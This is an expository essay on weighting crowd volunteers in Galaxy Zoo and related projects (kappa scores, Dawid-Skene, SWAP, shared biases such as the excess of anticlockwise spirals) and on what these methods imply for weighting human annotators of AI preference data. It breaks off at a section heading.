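For Galaxy Zoo 2, Willett and colleagues aimed only to reduce the influence of volunteers whose answers looked random, without giving anyone extra weight. They gave each vote a consistency score, κ (kappa), which is an average over all possible answers to the question. The value averaged is the vote fraction for the answer the volunteer chose, and 1 minus the vote fraction for each of the others.

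In their example, a question has three answers with vote fractions of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Volunteer's choice | Calculation | κ |
|---|---|---|
| The answer with 0.7 | (0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 3 | 0.8 |
| The answer with 0.2 | (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.9) / 3 | 0.467 |
| The answer with 0.1 | (0.3 + 0.8 + 0.1) / 3 | 0.4 |

Averaging κ over all of a person's votes gives their overall consistency, and the weight follows from that:

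*w* = min(1, (mean κ / 0.6)^8.5)

Anyone with a mean κ of 0.6 or more keeps a full vote. Below 0.6 the weight is (mean κ/0.6)^8.5, and the large exponent makes it fall steeply, to about 0.48 at a mean κ of 0.55, 0.21 at 0.5 and 0.03 at 0.4. The astronomers recalculated the vote fractions with the new weights and went through the process three times, by which point the weights had almost stopped changing.

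About 95% of volunteers kept the full weight of 1, and about 1% ended below 0.01. No volunteer's weight rose above 1, however consistent they were. Willett and colleagues later used the same formula for images from the Hubble Space Telescope and described the method as an attempt to be as egalitarian as possible.

The formula is also lenient toward random clicking. A volunteer who clicked at random on questions like the one in the table would have a mean κ of 0.556 and keep about half a vote. On yes-or-no questions, the same volunteer would have a mean κ of 0.5 and keep about a fifth of a vote. The score is higher when a question has more answers, because volunteers get credit for every unpopular answer they don't choose.

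The volunteers with the lowest weights had classified fewer than ten galaxies on average. This may be because volunteers improve with practice or because people who are bad at the task soon give up, but the Galaxy Zoo 2 data did not show which.

Weighting changed the Galaxy Zoo 2 catalogue very little. According to Walmsley and colleagues, the average change in a vote fraction was 0.0032, and for 94.8% of galaxies no vote fraction changed by more than 0.1. Most of the effect came from about 1% of volunteers, who answered "star or artifact" far too often, some of them for every galaxy. That answer ended the questions and brought up the next picture, so these people may have wanted to see a lot of galaxies. Because they could click through quickly, they cast a large share of the votes.

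For the later DECaLS images, Walmsley and colleagues replaced the formula with a simple rule. They discarded all the votes of anyone who had made at least 150 classifications and called more than half of the images artifacts. In the first two rounds, this removed 643 people (1.1% of the volunteers) and 11% of the classifications. The team also looked for other groups of volunteers with unusual voting patterns but found no strong evidence of any.

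A change to the questions then removed the problem. In the edition that *Galaxy Zoo: Cosmic Dawn* (2025) describes, volunteers who chose "star, artifact or bad zoom" then had to say which of the three it was, so the answer was no longer a short cut. The team found no cases of the old behaviour. Only 0.8% of logged-in volunteers would have had a weight below 1, and the team decided not to use weights.

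AI developers could learn from this and, before scoring annotators, check whether one answer lets people finish sooner. They would also find κ harder to use. Each galaxy in Galaxy Zoo 2 received about 44 votes, so the vote fraction used to judge a volunteer mostly reflected other people's opinions. If three annotators judge an item, each person's own vote is a third of the total, and the developer would have to leave it out when measuring that person's agreement with the others. If only one person judges each pair of replies, as often happens with preference data, there are no other votes to compare theirs with.

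### Estimating each kind of error

A single weight doesn't show what kind of mistakes a volunteer makes. One volunteer may report spiral arms in almost any blurry galaxy, while another reports them only when they are obvious. Both might agree with the majority 75% of the time, but a "spiral" vote from the cautious volunteer is much stronger evidence.

The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, estimates the true labels and each person's error rates together. It describes each person with a confusion matrix, a table of the probability of each answer for each true label. For a yes-or-no question, the table needs only two numbers. The hit rate is how often the person says "yes" when the true answer is yes, and the false-alarm rate is how often they say "yes" when it is no.

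Nobody knows the true labels or the error rates at the start, so the method works back and forth between them, as *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) explains:

1. Give each item a provisional probability for each label, for example its vote fractions.
2. Use those probabilities to estimate how often each person gives each answer to each type of item.
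3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximisation. It reaches a solution that small adjustments can't improve, but a better one may exist, so the result can depend on the starting point.

The 2008 Galaxy Zoo scheme also alternated between estimating people's reliability and estimating the labels, but it differs from the Dawid–Skene model in how much influence a good classifier can gain. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) points out that a fitted Dawid–Skene model amounts to a weighted vote. In the simplest case, where a question has two answers and a person is right with the same probability *p* whichever is true, the person's weight is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and someone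 who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first person outvotes five people like the second. In Galaxy Zoo 2, all six might have had a weight of 1. A person who guesses at random gets 0, and a person who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because their votes are evidence for the opposite answer.

This extra power depends on strong assumptions. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists them: each person behaves the same way throughout, their answer depends on an item only through its true label, and people's errors are independent once the true label is fixed. The second assumption implies that all spirals are equally hard to recognise, but faint ones are harder and mislead many people. The model would then count their matching mistakes as independent evidence and become too confident.

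The model also needs a lot of data about each person. For a question with *L* possible answers, it has to estimate *L*(*L* − 1) numbers per person. The first Galaxy Zoo had six buttons, so the model would have had to estimate 30 numbers per volunteer, and the most common number of votes per volunteer was also around 30. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) notes that the full model often overfits small datasets, meaning that it fits chance patterns as well as real ones. Simpler versions estimate one error rate per label, or a single rate for each person. Paid annotators may suit the full model better than volunteers, since each usually judges many items. But several annotators still have to judge the same items, or the model can't distinguish a careless person from a difficult item.

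In Galaxy Zoo Supernovae, volunteers looked for exploding stars, and researchers later found out which candidates were real, so they could check a model of this kind against the truth. Simpson and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers*, estimated a confusion matrix for each volunteer. Their method beat the project's existing practice of averaging volunteers' scores by a large margin. They warned that volunteers who have seen only a few real supernovae may have seen only easy or only hard ones, which would make their estimated error rates misleading.

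### Learning error rates from gold-standard items

If researchers already know the answers to some items, they can measure volunteers' error rates directly. Simmons, Lintott and colleagues (2017) did this for the first question when Galaxy Zoo classified Hubble images from the CANDELS survey. Measurements of how far each object's light spread out had already identified 263 bright stars and nearly 30,000 galaxies. Volunteers who told the two apart could receive a weight as high as 3 on that question, and those who repeatedly confused them could receive one as low as 0.01. The team had no known answers for the other questions, so they used κ instead.

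Volunteers on Space Warps, another Zooniverse project, looked for gravitational lenses, massive galaxies that bend the light of more distant galaxies into arcs. The project based its analysis on images with known answers, mixing simulated lenses and images known to contain no lens into the real images (Marshall et al., *Space Warps*, 2015). These test images made up about 40% of what new volunteers saw, falling to 10% as they gained experience. Volunteers were told immediately whether they had been right, so the project could use the same images to train them and measure their error rates.

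The project's software, called SWAP (Space Warps Analysis Pipeline), uses those error rates to keep a running probability for each real image. Every new vote changes the probability according to Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. After a "yes" vote, the calculation is

new probability = (*p* × hit rate) / (*p* × hit rate + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate)

where *p* is the probability before the vote. Suppose SWAP is deciding whether a galaxy has features such as arms or a disc, and starts from a probability of 0.5. A volunteer with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3 says "yes":

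(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73

A second volunteer with the same error rates also says "yes":

(0.73 × 0.8) / (0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.3) = 0.88

If a third such volunteer said "no", the probability would drop to 0.67. A vote from someone who guesses would leave it unchanged. A volunteer who was always wrong would be as useful as one who was always right, because SWAP would count each answer as its opposite. Once the probability passes an upper or lower limit, the project can stop showing the image, so easy images need few votes.

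In Space Warps, SWAP found about 90% of the simulated lenses with very few false alarms. When Marshall and colleagues gave every volunteer the same fixed error rates, the figure never reached 80% in the first stage of the project or 60% in the harder second stage. Estimating each volunteer's error rates therefore improved results much more than weighting by agreement did in Galaxy Zoo. The gain may be smaller on real lenses, because the team tested SWAP on the same simulated images it had used to measure the volunteers' error rates and left out simulated lenses that were too hard to see.

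### Re-running the Galaxy Zoo 2 votes

Beck, Scarlata and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating human and machine intelligence in galaxy morphology classification tasks*, asked how much work SWAP could have saved Galaxy Zoo 2. They fed SWAP the original votes on the first question in the order they arrived. They reduced the question to two answers, "featured" and "not", counting the few votes for "star or artifact" as "featured".

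Galaxy Zoo 2 had not tested its volunteers on galaxies with known classifications, so Beck and colleagues had to create a gold-standard set afterwards. Fifteen professional astronomers classified 3,496 galaxies that volunteers had already seen. At least five experts judged each galaxy, and the majority answer became the accepted one. SWAP processed the volunteers' votes on these galaxies first. The researchers then added a machine classifier and trained it on the galaxies that SWAP had finished, using five measurements of each galaxy's shape, such as how concentrated and symmetrical its light was.

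| Method | Days of voting | Galaxies finished | Votes used | Agreement with the original majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original project | 430 | 285,962 | 14,144,142 | – |
| SWAP | 92 | 226,124 | 2,298,772 | 95.7% |
| SWAP and machine classifier | 32 | 210,803 | 936,887 | 93.1% |

In its first 92 days, Galaxy Zoo 2 collected at least 30 votes each for only about 50,000 galaxies. SWAP finished labeling more than four times as many using the votes from those 92 days. Collecting fewer votes for every galaxy would not have worked as well. With ten votes per galaxy, roughly SWAP's average, fewer than 90% of Galaxy Zoo 2's labels would have matched its final ones. Reaching 95% would have taken 35 votes per galaxy.

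Some of the reduction in votes came from stopping early on easy galaxies, and some from knowing which volunteers were reliable. To separate the two, Beck and colleagues simulated a crowd in which everyone had the same, average error rates. With early stopping alone, a typical galaxy needed 30 votes, compared with nine when SWAP used each volunteer's own error rates. That is a large gain given that half of the volunteers had classified only one or two gold-standard galaxies, which gave SWAP little evidence of their reliability. The result fits earlier work on Galaxy Zoo data, which, according to *Ideas for Citizen Science in Astronomy* (2014), suggested that 30% of the votes could be enough.

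The last column of the table measures agreement with the original crowd rather than accuracy, so it shows that SWAP could reach nearly the same answers with less work, but not that its answers were better. Most of the disagreements were over galaxies on which the crowd had been almost evenly split. Others occurred because SWAP trusted good classifiers too much. Two volunteers with nearly perfect records could decide a galaxy's label, and occasionally they were wrong. Beck and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum number of votes to prevent this.

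The crowd seems to have been mistaken in some cases. The machine classifier labelled as featured 7,060 galaxies that most volunteers had called smooth. The researchers looked at several hundred of these and judged that most did have features. Many were plain discs without arms or a strong bar. A scheme that weights volunteers by their agreement with the crowd would have penalised anyone who noticed those discs. A scheme that uses gold-standard items can reward them if the experts who set the accepted answers noticed the discs too.

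The saving is also limited to the first question. If SWAP stopped after nine votes, too few people would have answered the later questions about bars or spiral arms.

AI developers could save money by collecting nine votes per item instead of thirty, but only on tasks in which several people judge the same item, such as deciding whether a reply breaks a safety rule. On ordinary preference comparisons, gold-standard items could still show which annotators to trust, if the developer can find pairs with an accepted answer, such as a pair in which one reply contains an arithmetic mistake. But someone who catches every arithmetic mistake may still be a poor judge of tact, and when two careful people have different tastes, neither has an error rate to measure.

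## Weighting annotators who may simply disagree

If a developer judges annotators by how often each one agrees with the others, as Galaxy Zoo's astronomers mostly did with volunteers, people with unusual tastes will look unreliable, and their choices will count for less in training.

### A reliability parameter for each annotator

The basic Bradley–Terry model predicts a choice from the gap between two replies' scores and ignores who is choosing. The usual extension, which Liu and colleagues describe, gives each annotator a parameter β (beta) that multiplies the gap:

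P(this annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*a* − *b*)))

The scores *a* and *b* are the same for everyone, and β sets how closely a person's choices follow them. The table is for the case where reply A scores one point more than reply B.

| β | Chance of choosing A | Kind of annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | Careful |
| 1 | 0.73 | As in the basic model |
| 0 | 0.50 | Random |
| −1 | 0.27 | Reversed: usually picks the lower-scoring reply |

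Nobody knows the scores or the values of β beforehand, so the developer estimates them together, choosing the combination that makes the recorded choices most probable. Annotators with a large β have the most influence on the scores. Those with a β of zero have none, and a choice by someone with a negative β counts in favour of the reply they rejected.

The model assumes one ranking of replies, which people follow more or less closely, so it can't describe someone who reads carefully but has different preferences. It also gives each person a single β for every topic, although a programmer may judge code well but poetry poorly. Liu and colleagues describe newer versions in which β varies with the type of prompt or the annotator's background.

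### Seventy people against thirty

Suppose 100 annotators carefully read and judge the same pairs of replies. Both replies in each pair are accurate, but one is short and the other is detailed. Seventy annotators always choose the short reply, and thirty always choose the detailed one.

On a question with two answers, the consistency score κ that Willett and colleagues used for Galaxy Zoo 2 is simply the share of people who gave the same answer. It is 0.7 for the majority, who keep a full vote each, and 0.3 for the minority, whose weight is

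(0.3 / 0.6)^8.5 ≈ 0.003

The thirty people together now have less than a tenth of one vote. Someone who clicked at random would keep about a fifth of a vote, 77 times as much as a careful person who likes detail.

The 2008 rule, which sets each person's weight to the average support for their answers, reaches the same result more slowly. In the first round, the weights of majority and minority members are in the ratio 70 to 30, and each further round multiplies that ratio by 7/3.

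| Round | Majority's share of the weighted vote |
|---|---|
| Equal votes | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.99 |

The majority's share continues towards 1, eventually leaving the minority with almost no influence. Even a 51–49 split would end this way, although the majority would take more than 100 rounds to reach 99%. Lintott and colleagues had warned that their rule favours the majority.

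The β model can even reverse a minority's votes. If the scores come to follow the majority, the thirty people get a negative β, and their votes for detailed replies count as evidence for short ones, as if all 100 annotators had asked for short replies.

Short replies would have won this vote without weighting, but weighting makes the win look overwhelming. The score gap that fits the original votes is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or 0.85. With the Galaxy Zoo 2 weights, the gap is 6.7. Reinforcement learning would then push the language model much harder towards short replies, and the developer could not see from the scores that three people in ten wanted more detail.

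### Why galaxy votes did not behave like this

In Galaxy Zoo these formulas changed the results very little, probably because volunteers did not divide into the same two camps on every galaxy. Most disagreement came from the picture, since people who would all agree about a bright spiral split over a faint one. A volunteer in the minority on one galaxy was usually in the majority on the next.

Suppose instead that in 80% of the pairs one reply is plainly wrong and all 100 annotators reject it, and that they split 70–30 only on the rest. The minority's average κ is now 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86, and everyone keeps a full vote. Under the 2008 rule, the majority's share on the disputed pairs rises from 0.70 to 0.72 and then stops changing.

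The Galaxy Zoo 2 formula reduces the minority's weight only when more than 57% of the pairs are disputed. Random mistakes lower that figure by bringing everyone closer to the cut-off for reduced weight. If each person also went against their own taste or judgement a fifth of the time, the figure would fall to about 32%.

The danger therefore depends on how much of the data is a matter of taste. That share may be growing in preference comparisons, because developers have less reason to pay people to judge answers that a program can check. Those checkable answers are the easy cases that protected the minority in the calculation above.

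### Careless or dissenting?

Votes alone do not always show whether an annotator is careless or has different preferences. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, give an example from a chatbot that shows its users two replies, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. They describe each user by an attentiveness η (eta), which runs from 0 for a coin-tosser to 1 for someone who always judges properly:

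P(user picks the stronger model's reply) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here μ (mu) is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model. Suppose a user picks it 60% of the time. That user is fully attentive if μ is 0.6, but attentive only a fifth of the time if μ is 1. The votes are the same in both cases, so Cai and Li need outside information, such as a few dozen pairs labelled by experts, to estimate μ.

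The β model has a similar gap, because reversing the sign of every score and every β leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The votes therefore fit equally well whether seventy people are reliable and thirty are reversed, or thirty are reliable and seventy are reversed. Developers need something other than the votes to decide between these, and in practice they usually assume that the larger group is reliable.

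When many people judge the same items, the pattern of votes can still help distinguish carelessness from real disagreement. Thirty people who like detail agree with each other even when they disagree with the majority, whereas careless people disagree with both the majority and each other. But a single person with an unusual taste has nobody to agree with, and if that taste matches the majority's half the time, their votes look like random clicking.

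### Tests on simulated annotators

Much of the evidence for weighting comes from simulations, in which researchers choose the right answers and add the errors themselves. In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 annotators who compared short clips of simulated robots walking. Most of the annotators were wrong between 15% and 40% of the time. They used a method called the spectral meta-learner to calculate weights from who voted with whom.

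The weighted vote was more accurate than a simple majority in about 90% of the crowds, but mostly by less than 4 percentage points. The gain was larger when annotators differed more in accuracy. Small gains could still add up, because the robot learned from new labels repeatedly. In a crowd where weighting improved accuracy by about 4 points, robots trained on the weighted votes did better on all three tasks tested.

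Chhan and colleagues also simulated annotators with different tastes. Eleven wanted a hopping robot to move forward quickly and four wanted it to jump high. The weights separated the two groups at about zero. A developer who used these weights to combine the votes would ignore the four or reverse their votes. But the weights can also sort people into groups. The researchers did this automatically for a crowd of 150, split 110 to 40, and then combined the votes within each group. The resulting labels were wrong about 1% of the time for the minority and never for the majority.

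The weights separated the groups only while the groups disagreed. Later in training, the robot had learned to do both things well, so the same clips pleased everyone.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) deals with reversed annotators. Its method learns a β-like trust value between −1 and 1 for each annotator while training the reward model. The annotators were again simulated, and each judged a separate set of pairs. The table shows how often the learned scores matched the true ones rather than their opposite, over 200 runs for each team.

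| Team of four | Runs with the right scores |
|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% |

With ten annotators, the method succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable people outnumbered reversed ones, and failed once reversed people were in the majority. This is because all scores begin at zero and all annotators begin with equal trust, so the first training step is close to a plain majority vote. Later steps increase trust in whoever agreed with that vote. When training started from large random scores instead, the team with one reversed member succeeded in only 36% of runs.

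Weighting annotators can help a lot when most of them are reliable. On one robot-arm task where one annotator in four gave reversed votes, Hosseini and colleagues' method reached about 85% success, while a standard method that trusted everyone equally stayed near zero. An annotator who consistently gave reversed votes was often more useful than one who voted at random, because the method could flip every vote.

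That treatment is right for a saboteur, or for someone who has misread the instructions and keeps clicking the worse reply. But people who like detailed answers produce the same pattern of votes. In the simulation, the researchers can identify an annotator as reversed because they set the true scores beforehand, which nobody can do for a matter of taste.

Cai and Li tested their method on 400 simulated users who gave 50 labels each. They used an existing reward model to simulate attentive choices and coin tosses to simulate inattentive ones. They removed the 20% of users who seemed least attentive and trained a language model on the remaining votes. In four tests, this raised its win rate against the untrained version by 1 to 6 percentage points. The method depends on showing replies from unequal models, and it brought no gain when both replies came from the same model.

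All the attentive users in this simulation had the same preferences, because the same reward model determined their votes. A real user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would seem inattentive, and the filter could remove that user's votes.

### Tests on real annotators

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) used real judgements of helpfulness from two datasets, with 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators in MultiPref and 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. They fitted a Dawid–Skene model in which annotators could choose the first reply, the second reply or a tie. They used its estimates of annotators' reliability to choose a winner for each pair, then gave more weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed.

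They tried this with two language models and three ways of training directly on comparisons. Of 36 benchmark scores, 32 rose and 4 fell, and 15 of the increases were statistically significant. The table shows which parts of the method helped in one case, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on MultiPref. The benchmark is Arena-Hard, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of an early GPT-4.

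| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None on preferences | 36.9% |
| Equal votes | 43.7% |
| Equal votes, without the pairs annotators felt least sure about | 45.2% |
| Extra weight for agreement, without the reliability estimates | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimates used only to choose winners | 45.4% |
| Full method | 46.6% |

Reliability weighting helped, but about half the gain on this benchmark came from asking annotators how sure they were. The full method did less well on HelpSteer2, where the same model scored 35.0% with equal votes and 36.7% with the full method, still slightly below the 36.9% it scored before any training on preferences.

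The reason weighting helped is less clear. Huang and colleagues assume each comparison has a hidden true preference, though they describe it as a statistical summary and don't claim it is the one correct answer. Their method labelled many more pairs as ties (29% of MultiPref, up from 12%), and they left ties out of training. Some of these pairs were probably confusing or carelessly judged, but on others people may have wanted different things. We can't distinguish these explanations using a benchmark with a single AI judge, because a model could score higher by fitting one common taste more closely.

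The reliability scores should also be interpreted with caution. The average score on MultiPref was 0.646, but some annotators scored below 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that most of these annotators had judged very few pairs, so their low scores mainly reflected a lack of data.

An alternative is to predict the whole range of opinion instead of one true preference. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked when this needs anything more elaborate than averaging. Thirty-nine crowdworkers in Thailand used an 11-point scale to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics with relatives at holiday gatherings. The researchers used answers from up to 20 of them to predict the other 19's answers. They compared an average adjusted towards a typical result with a neural network that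 could learn each person's habits.

| Answer scale | People the neural network needed to match averaging |
|---|---|
| 2 points | About 17 instead of 18 |
| 5 points | 44% fewer |
| 11 points | 54% fewer |

The 2-point and 5-point answers came from grouping the 11-point ones, so the people and questions were the same. Finer scales helped because they show people's scoring habits. If a harsh marker gives a question −1, others will probably score it higher, but a bare "no" doesn't show how harsh the marker is.

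This result matters for AI training because developers often collect graded preferences, such as "slightly better" or "much better", and then reduce them to a winner and a loser, which discards most of the information an elaborate method could use. Kagrecha and colleagues estimate that on 5-point scales a learned method could need about 20% fewer labels, even counting the extra ones used to train it. However, they tested it on questions about attitudes and did not train a language model on the results.

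The finding is compatible with Galaxy Zoo 2, where the SWAP software saved many votes on a question with two answers. SWAP only had to find the more likely label, whereas Kagrecha and colleagues wanted the proportions, so the correct result in the 70–30 example would be 70–30. There is no reason to give a dissenter's answer less weight when it is part of what the method has to predict.

### Forty votes per galaxy, few per comparison

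Galaxy Zoo's data were unusually good for estimating volunteers' reliability. Galaxy Zoo 2 required volunteers to register, and its database recorded who classified which image and when, so the astronomers could compare each person with dozens of others who had seen the same galaxy.

Public preference datasets usually don't include both annotator identities and several people's labels for the same item, partly because of cost, according to Chhan and colleagues. Huang and colleagues found very few public datasets with several judgements per comparison. One of these, HelpSteer2, does not identify who made each judgement, so they treated each position in the list of judgements as one person, which gave them six "annotators". They found consistent differences between the positions, but a position may contain many people's work, so its score does not show which people are reliable.

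Without annotator identities, a developer can't estimate β, find groups of like-minded annotators or learn any individual's taste. The developer can still count the votes on each pair and discard pairs with low agreement, but that also discards pairs on which annotators' tastes differ. A company that collects its own data can avoid the problem by recording who made each judgement, but outside researchers have to work with what the company publishes.

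Too few votes also hide the size of a minority. If three people drawn at random from the 70–30 population judge a pair, they will all agree 37% of the time, and the minority's choice will win 22% of the time. With forty people, the minority's choice will win less than 1% of the time.

A developer can learn something about annotators' reliability from even one judgement per pair, if it's known who made each judgement, because the reward model predicts what other people would have chosen. Hosseini and colleagues relied on this when they gave each simulated annotator separate pairs. But their proof that votes determine the scores and trust values, up to sign and an arbitrary constant, requires annotators to share some comparisons. A developer who can't afford forty votes on every pair could still give everyone a small common set.

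### Separating carelessness from taste

Before choosing weights, a developer can ask what kind of disagreement to expect. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, distinguish three kinds of labelling task. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so disagreement is error. Classifying images can have clear guidelines and still leave room for reasonable disagreement. Identifying sexist language depends on people's beliefs and experiences, so the disagreement is worth keeping. But people also misread and get tired on subjective tasks, so a developer still needs a way to detect carelessness.

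One way is to show people the same pair again later, with the order of the replies swapped. If someone chooses reply A with probability *p* each time, and the two choices are independent, the chance of choosing the same reply twice is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is about 0.9 for someone who chooses A 95% of the time or B 95% of the time, and 0.5 for someone who clicks at random. Repetition therefore measures how consistent people are, regardless of which side they take. In the 70–30 example, both groups would keep their full weight.

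Twenty repeated pairs would catch most random clickers, who have about a 2% chance of repeating their earlier choice on 15 or more of them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also uses annotators' inconsistency to check whether their choices reflect real preferences, and reports that this inconsistency varies between subjects and affects the combined result. But repeats take judgements away from new pairs, and people may remember their earlier choice. Someone who always picks the longer reply to save effort would also pass the check. Galaxy Zoo 2 never used it. When a volunteer classified a galaxy twice, which happened for about 1% of galaxies, Willett and colleagues kept only the last classification.

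Test questions can catch carelessness too, if taste does not affect the answer. For example, one reply might answer a different question from the one the user asked, and annotators should reject it whether they like short replies or detailed ones. The developer can then base weights on these tests rather than on agreement with the crowd, though passing shows only that an annotator was paying attention.

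Test questions on subjective matters are riskier, because they can train people to apply a rule that few of them believe in. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a study of television violence whose researchers worked hard to make their coders agree. The coders ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Neither check is practical for ordinary chatbot users, as Cai and Li point out. A company can't choose what its users ask or make them judge the same replies twice.

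After dealing with careless annotators, the developer still has to decide how to handle real differences in taste. One option is to train a separate reward model for each group, as in the simulation with the hopping robot. Finding the groups requires enough shared comparisons, and Chhan and colleagues' method requires every annotator to judge every pair. Using one model per group also treats everyone in a group as alike, although a person may want short answers about cooking and long ones about medicine.

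A personalised reward model instead lets the score depend on the person as well as the reply. In one version that Liu and colleagues describe, the score is

score = **v**ᵀ Θ φ

where **v** is a list of numbers describing the person, φ (phi) is a list describing the prompt and reply, and Θ (theta) is a table of numbers that says how the two combine. The developer restricts Θ so that a few patterns of taste, such as liking detail or disliking jokes, account for most differences between people. Annotators can then share what the model learns, and it doesn't have to start from nothing for each one.

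In the 70–30 example, a personalised model could give short replies to seventy people and detailed ones to thirty. Astronomers have no use for a separate galaxy catalogue for each volunteer, but a chatbot can easily give different people different answers. Learning what each person wants is harder. According to Chhan and colleagues, one such method needs 7,500 comparisons per user, far more than most people will ever make. With less data, the model may treat a person's careless clicks as preferences.

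## Errors that the whole crowd shares

Reliability weights can't remove a mistake that nearly every volunteer makes. Random error, which comes from who happened to vote and from slips such as clicking the wrong button, raises the vote fraction on some galaxies and lowers it on others. A shared bias instead pushes most volunteers' votes in the same direction.

Suppose 60% of people would see spiral arms in a sharp picture of a galaxy, but only 45% see them in the blurred picture on the website. The shared bias is 0.15 however many people vote, while the random error for *n* votes is √(0.45 × 0.55 / *n*). The last column of the table combines the two by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

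| Votes | Random error | Shared bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.157 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 40 | 0.079 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 4,000 | 0.008 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Increasing the number of votes from 40 to 4,000 cuts the random error by 90% but hardly changes the total error. The extra votes can also mislead, because a random error of 0.008 makes a wrong fraction look very precise. To find a shared bias, researchers need information about the right answers from a source other than the votes.

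### Which way spirals turn

The first Galaxy Zoo had separate buttons for clockwise and anticlockwise spirals, partly because the physicist Michael Longo had reported in 2007 that one direction seemed to be more common than the other. A galaxy that turns clockwise as seen from Earth would turn anticlockwise as seen from its far side, so the two kinds should be about equally common if the universe has no preferred direction.

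Before weighting, the "clean" sample, which used an 80% threshold, held 18,471 anticlockwise spirals and 17,100 clockwise ones. If each galaxy's direction were a coin toss, the anticlockwise count would typically differ from half the total by about 94. It was 685 above half, more than seven times that difference.

Land and colleagues first suspected that the excess of anticlockwise galaxies came from the volunteers rather than from a real pattern in the universe. The excess was about the same at every distance, even though different physical processes dominate at different distances. Volunteers in general clicked the anticlockwise button more often, so a few troublemakers could not explain the excess.

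To test this, the team put new versions of 91,303 objects on the site from 28 November 2007. These were the galaxies with at least 95% agreement at the time of selection and a random 5% of the rest. Volunteers saw each one in monochrome and in two mirrored versions. Mirroring reverses a spiral's apparent direction, so a real excess of spirals in one direction would have switched to the other button. The table gives each button's average share of the votes, adjusted to represent the whole collection.

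| Version | Clockwise | Anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Monochrome, not mirrored | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| Mirrored | 5.6% | 5.9% |

The excess did not reverse. Volunteers favoured the anticlockwise button whichever way the galaxies turned.

Land and colleagues then counted galaxies in an effectively random part of the sample. In monochrome, 923 anticlockwise and 839 clockwise spirals passed the 80% threshold, and in the mirrored versions 905 and 864 did. When a galaxy had to pass both before and after mirroring, 739 of each remained. Every galaxy had to pass once as a clockwise spiral and once as an anticlockwise one, so neither direction had an advantage. The exact tie is partly luck, because the counts before this step had errors of about 25.

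The bias only made it slightly easier for an anticlockwise spiral to reach the 80% threshold. It did not give individual galaxies the wrong label, since that would have required about 35 strangers to click the same wrong button. Most galaxies had no mirrored votes, so for the full catalogue the team lowered the clockwise threshold to 78%, which gave 18,467 clockwise spirals and 18,471 anticlockwise. They chose 78% to make the totals match, so the closeness of the totals is not further evidence. They also warned against comparing the two counts within part of the catalogue, since the bias might vary with distance or brightness.

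### Where the extra votes came from

Land and colleagues could not tell whether people see anticlockwise patterns more easily or whether the site's design encouraged the clicks. The cause is still unknown, but Hayes, Davis and Silva (2016), in *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding*, worked out where the extra votes came from. Volunteers almost never disagreed about a galaxy's direction. When the arms were hard to see, some people called the galaxy elliptical or edge-on and others reported a spiral. Volunteers were slightly more likely to report such a spiral if it was anticlockwise. The extra anticlockwise votes therefore replaced votes for "elliptical" and "edge-on", and hardly any for "clockwise".

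Hayes and colleagues tested this by automating each half of the job. One program traced the arms and measured their direction. When they mirrored 29,250 images, it reversed its answer for all but five. They also trained a model to predict how many people would see a spiral, using only measurements that carry no information about direction. The table shows the counts for galaxies in which more than half the votes, real or predicted, were for a clockwise or anticlockwise spiral. The last column gives the size of the difference, in standard deviations.

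| Spirals picked by | Direction judged by | Anticlockwise | Clockwise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Volunteers | 25,625 | 24,572 | 4.7 |
| Volunteers | Program | 25,417 | 24,780 | 2.8 |
| Model | Volunteers | 19,829 | 19,743 | 0.4 |
| Model | Program | 19,800 | 19,772 | 0.1 |

Much of the excess remained after the people who judged direction were replaced, but replacing those who picked the spirals removed nearly all of it. Selection may also have biased Longo's study. He mirrored images at random while judging their direction, but his sample consisted of galaxies that had looked clear to the eye. Land and colleagues suggested that this could explain why the sample contained more anticlockwise spirals. When they reanalysed his data and allowed for an overall bias, the evidence for a preferred axis largely disappeared.

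AI developers make a similar selection when they discard comparisons on which annotators disagree. If annotators share a slight liking for long replies, they will agree more easily on pairs in which the longer reply is better than on pairs in which the shorter one is. The filtered data will then contain too many pairs in which the longer reply wins, even if every remaining label is correct.

### Colour, and the effect of being tested

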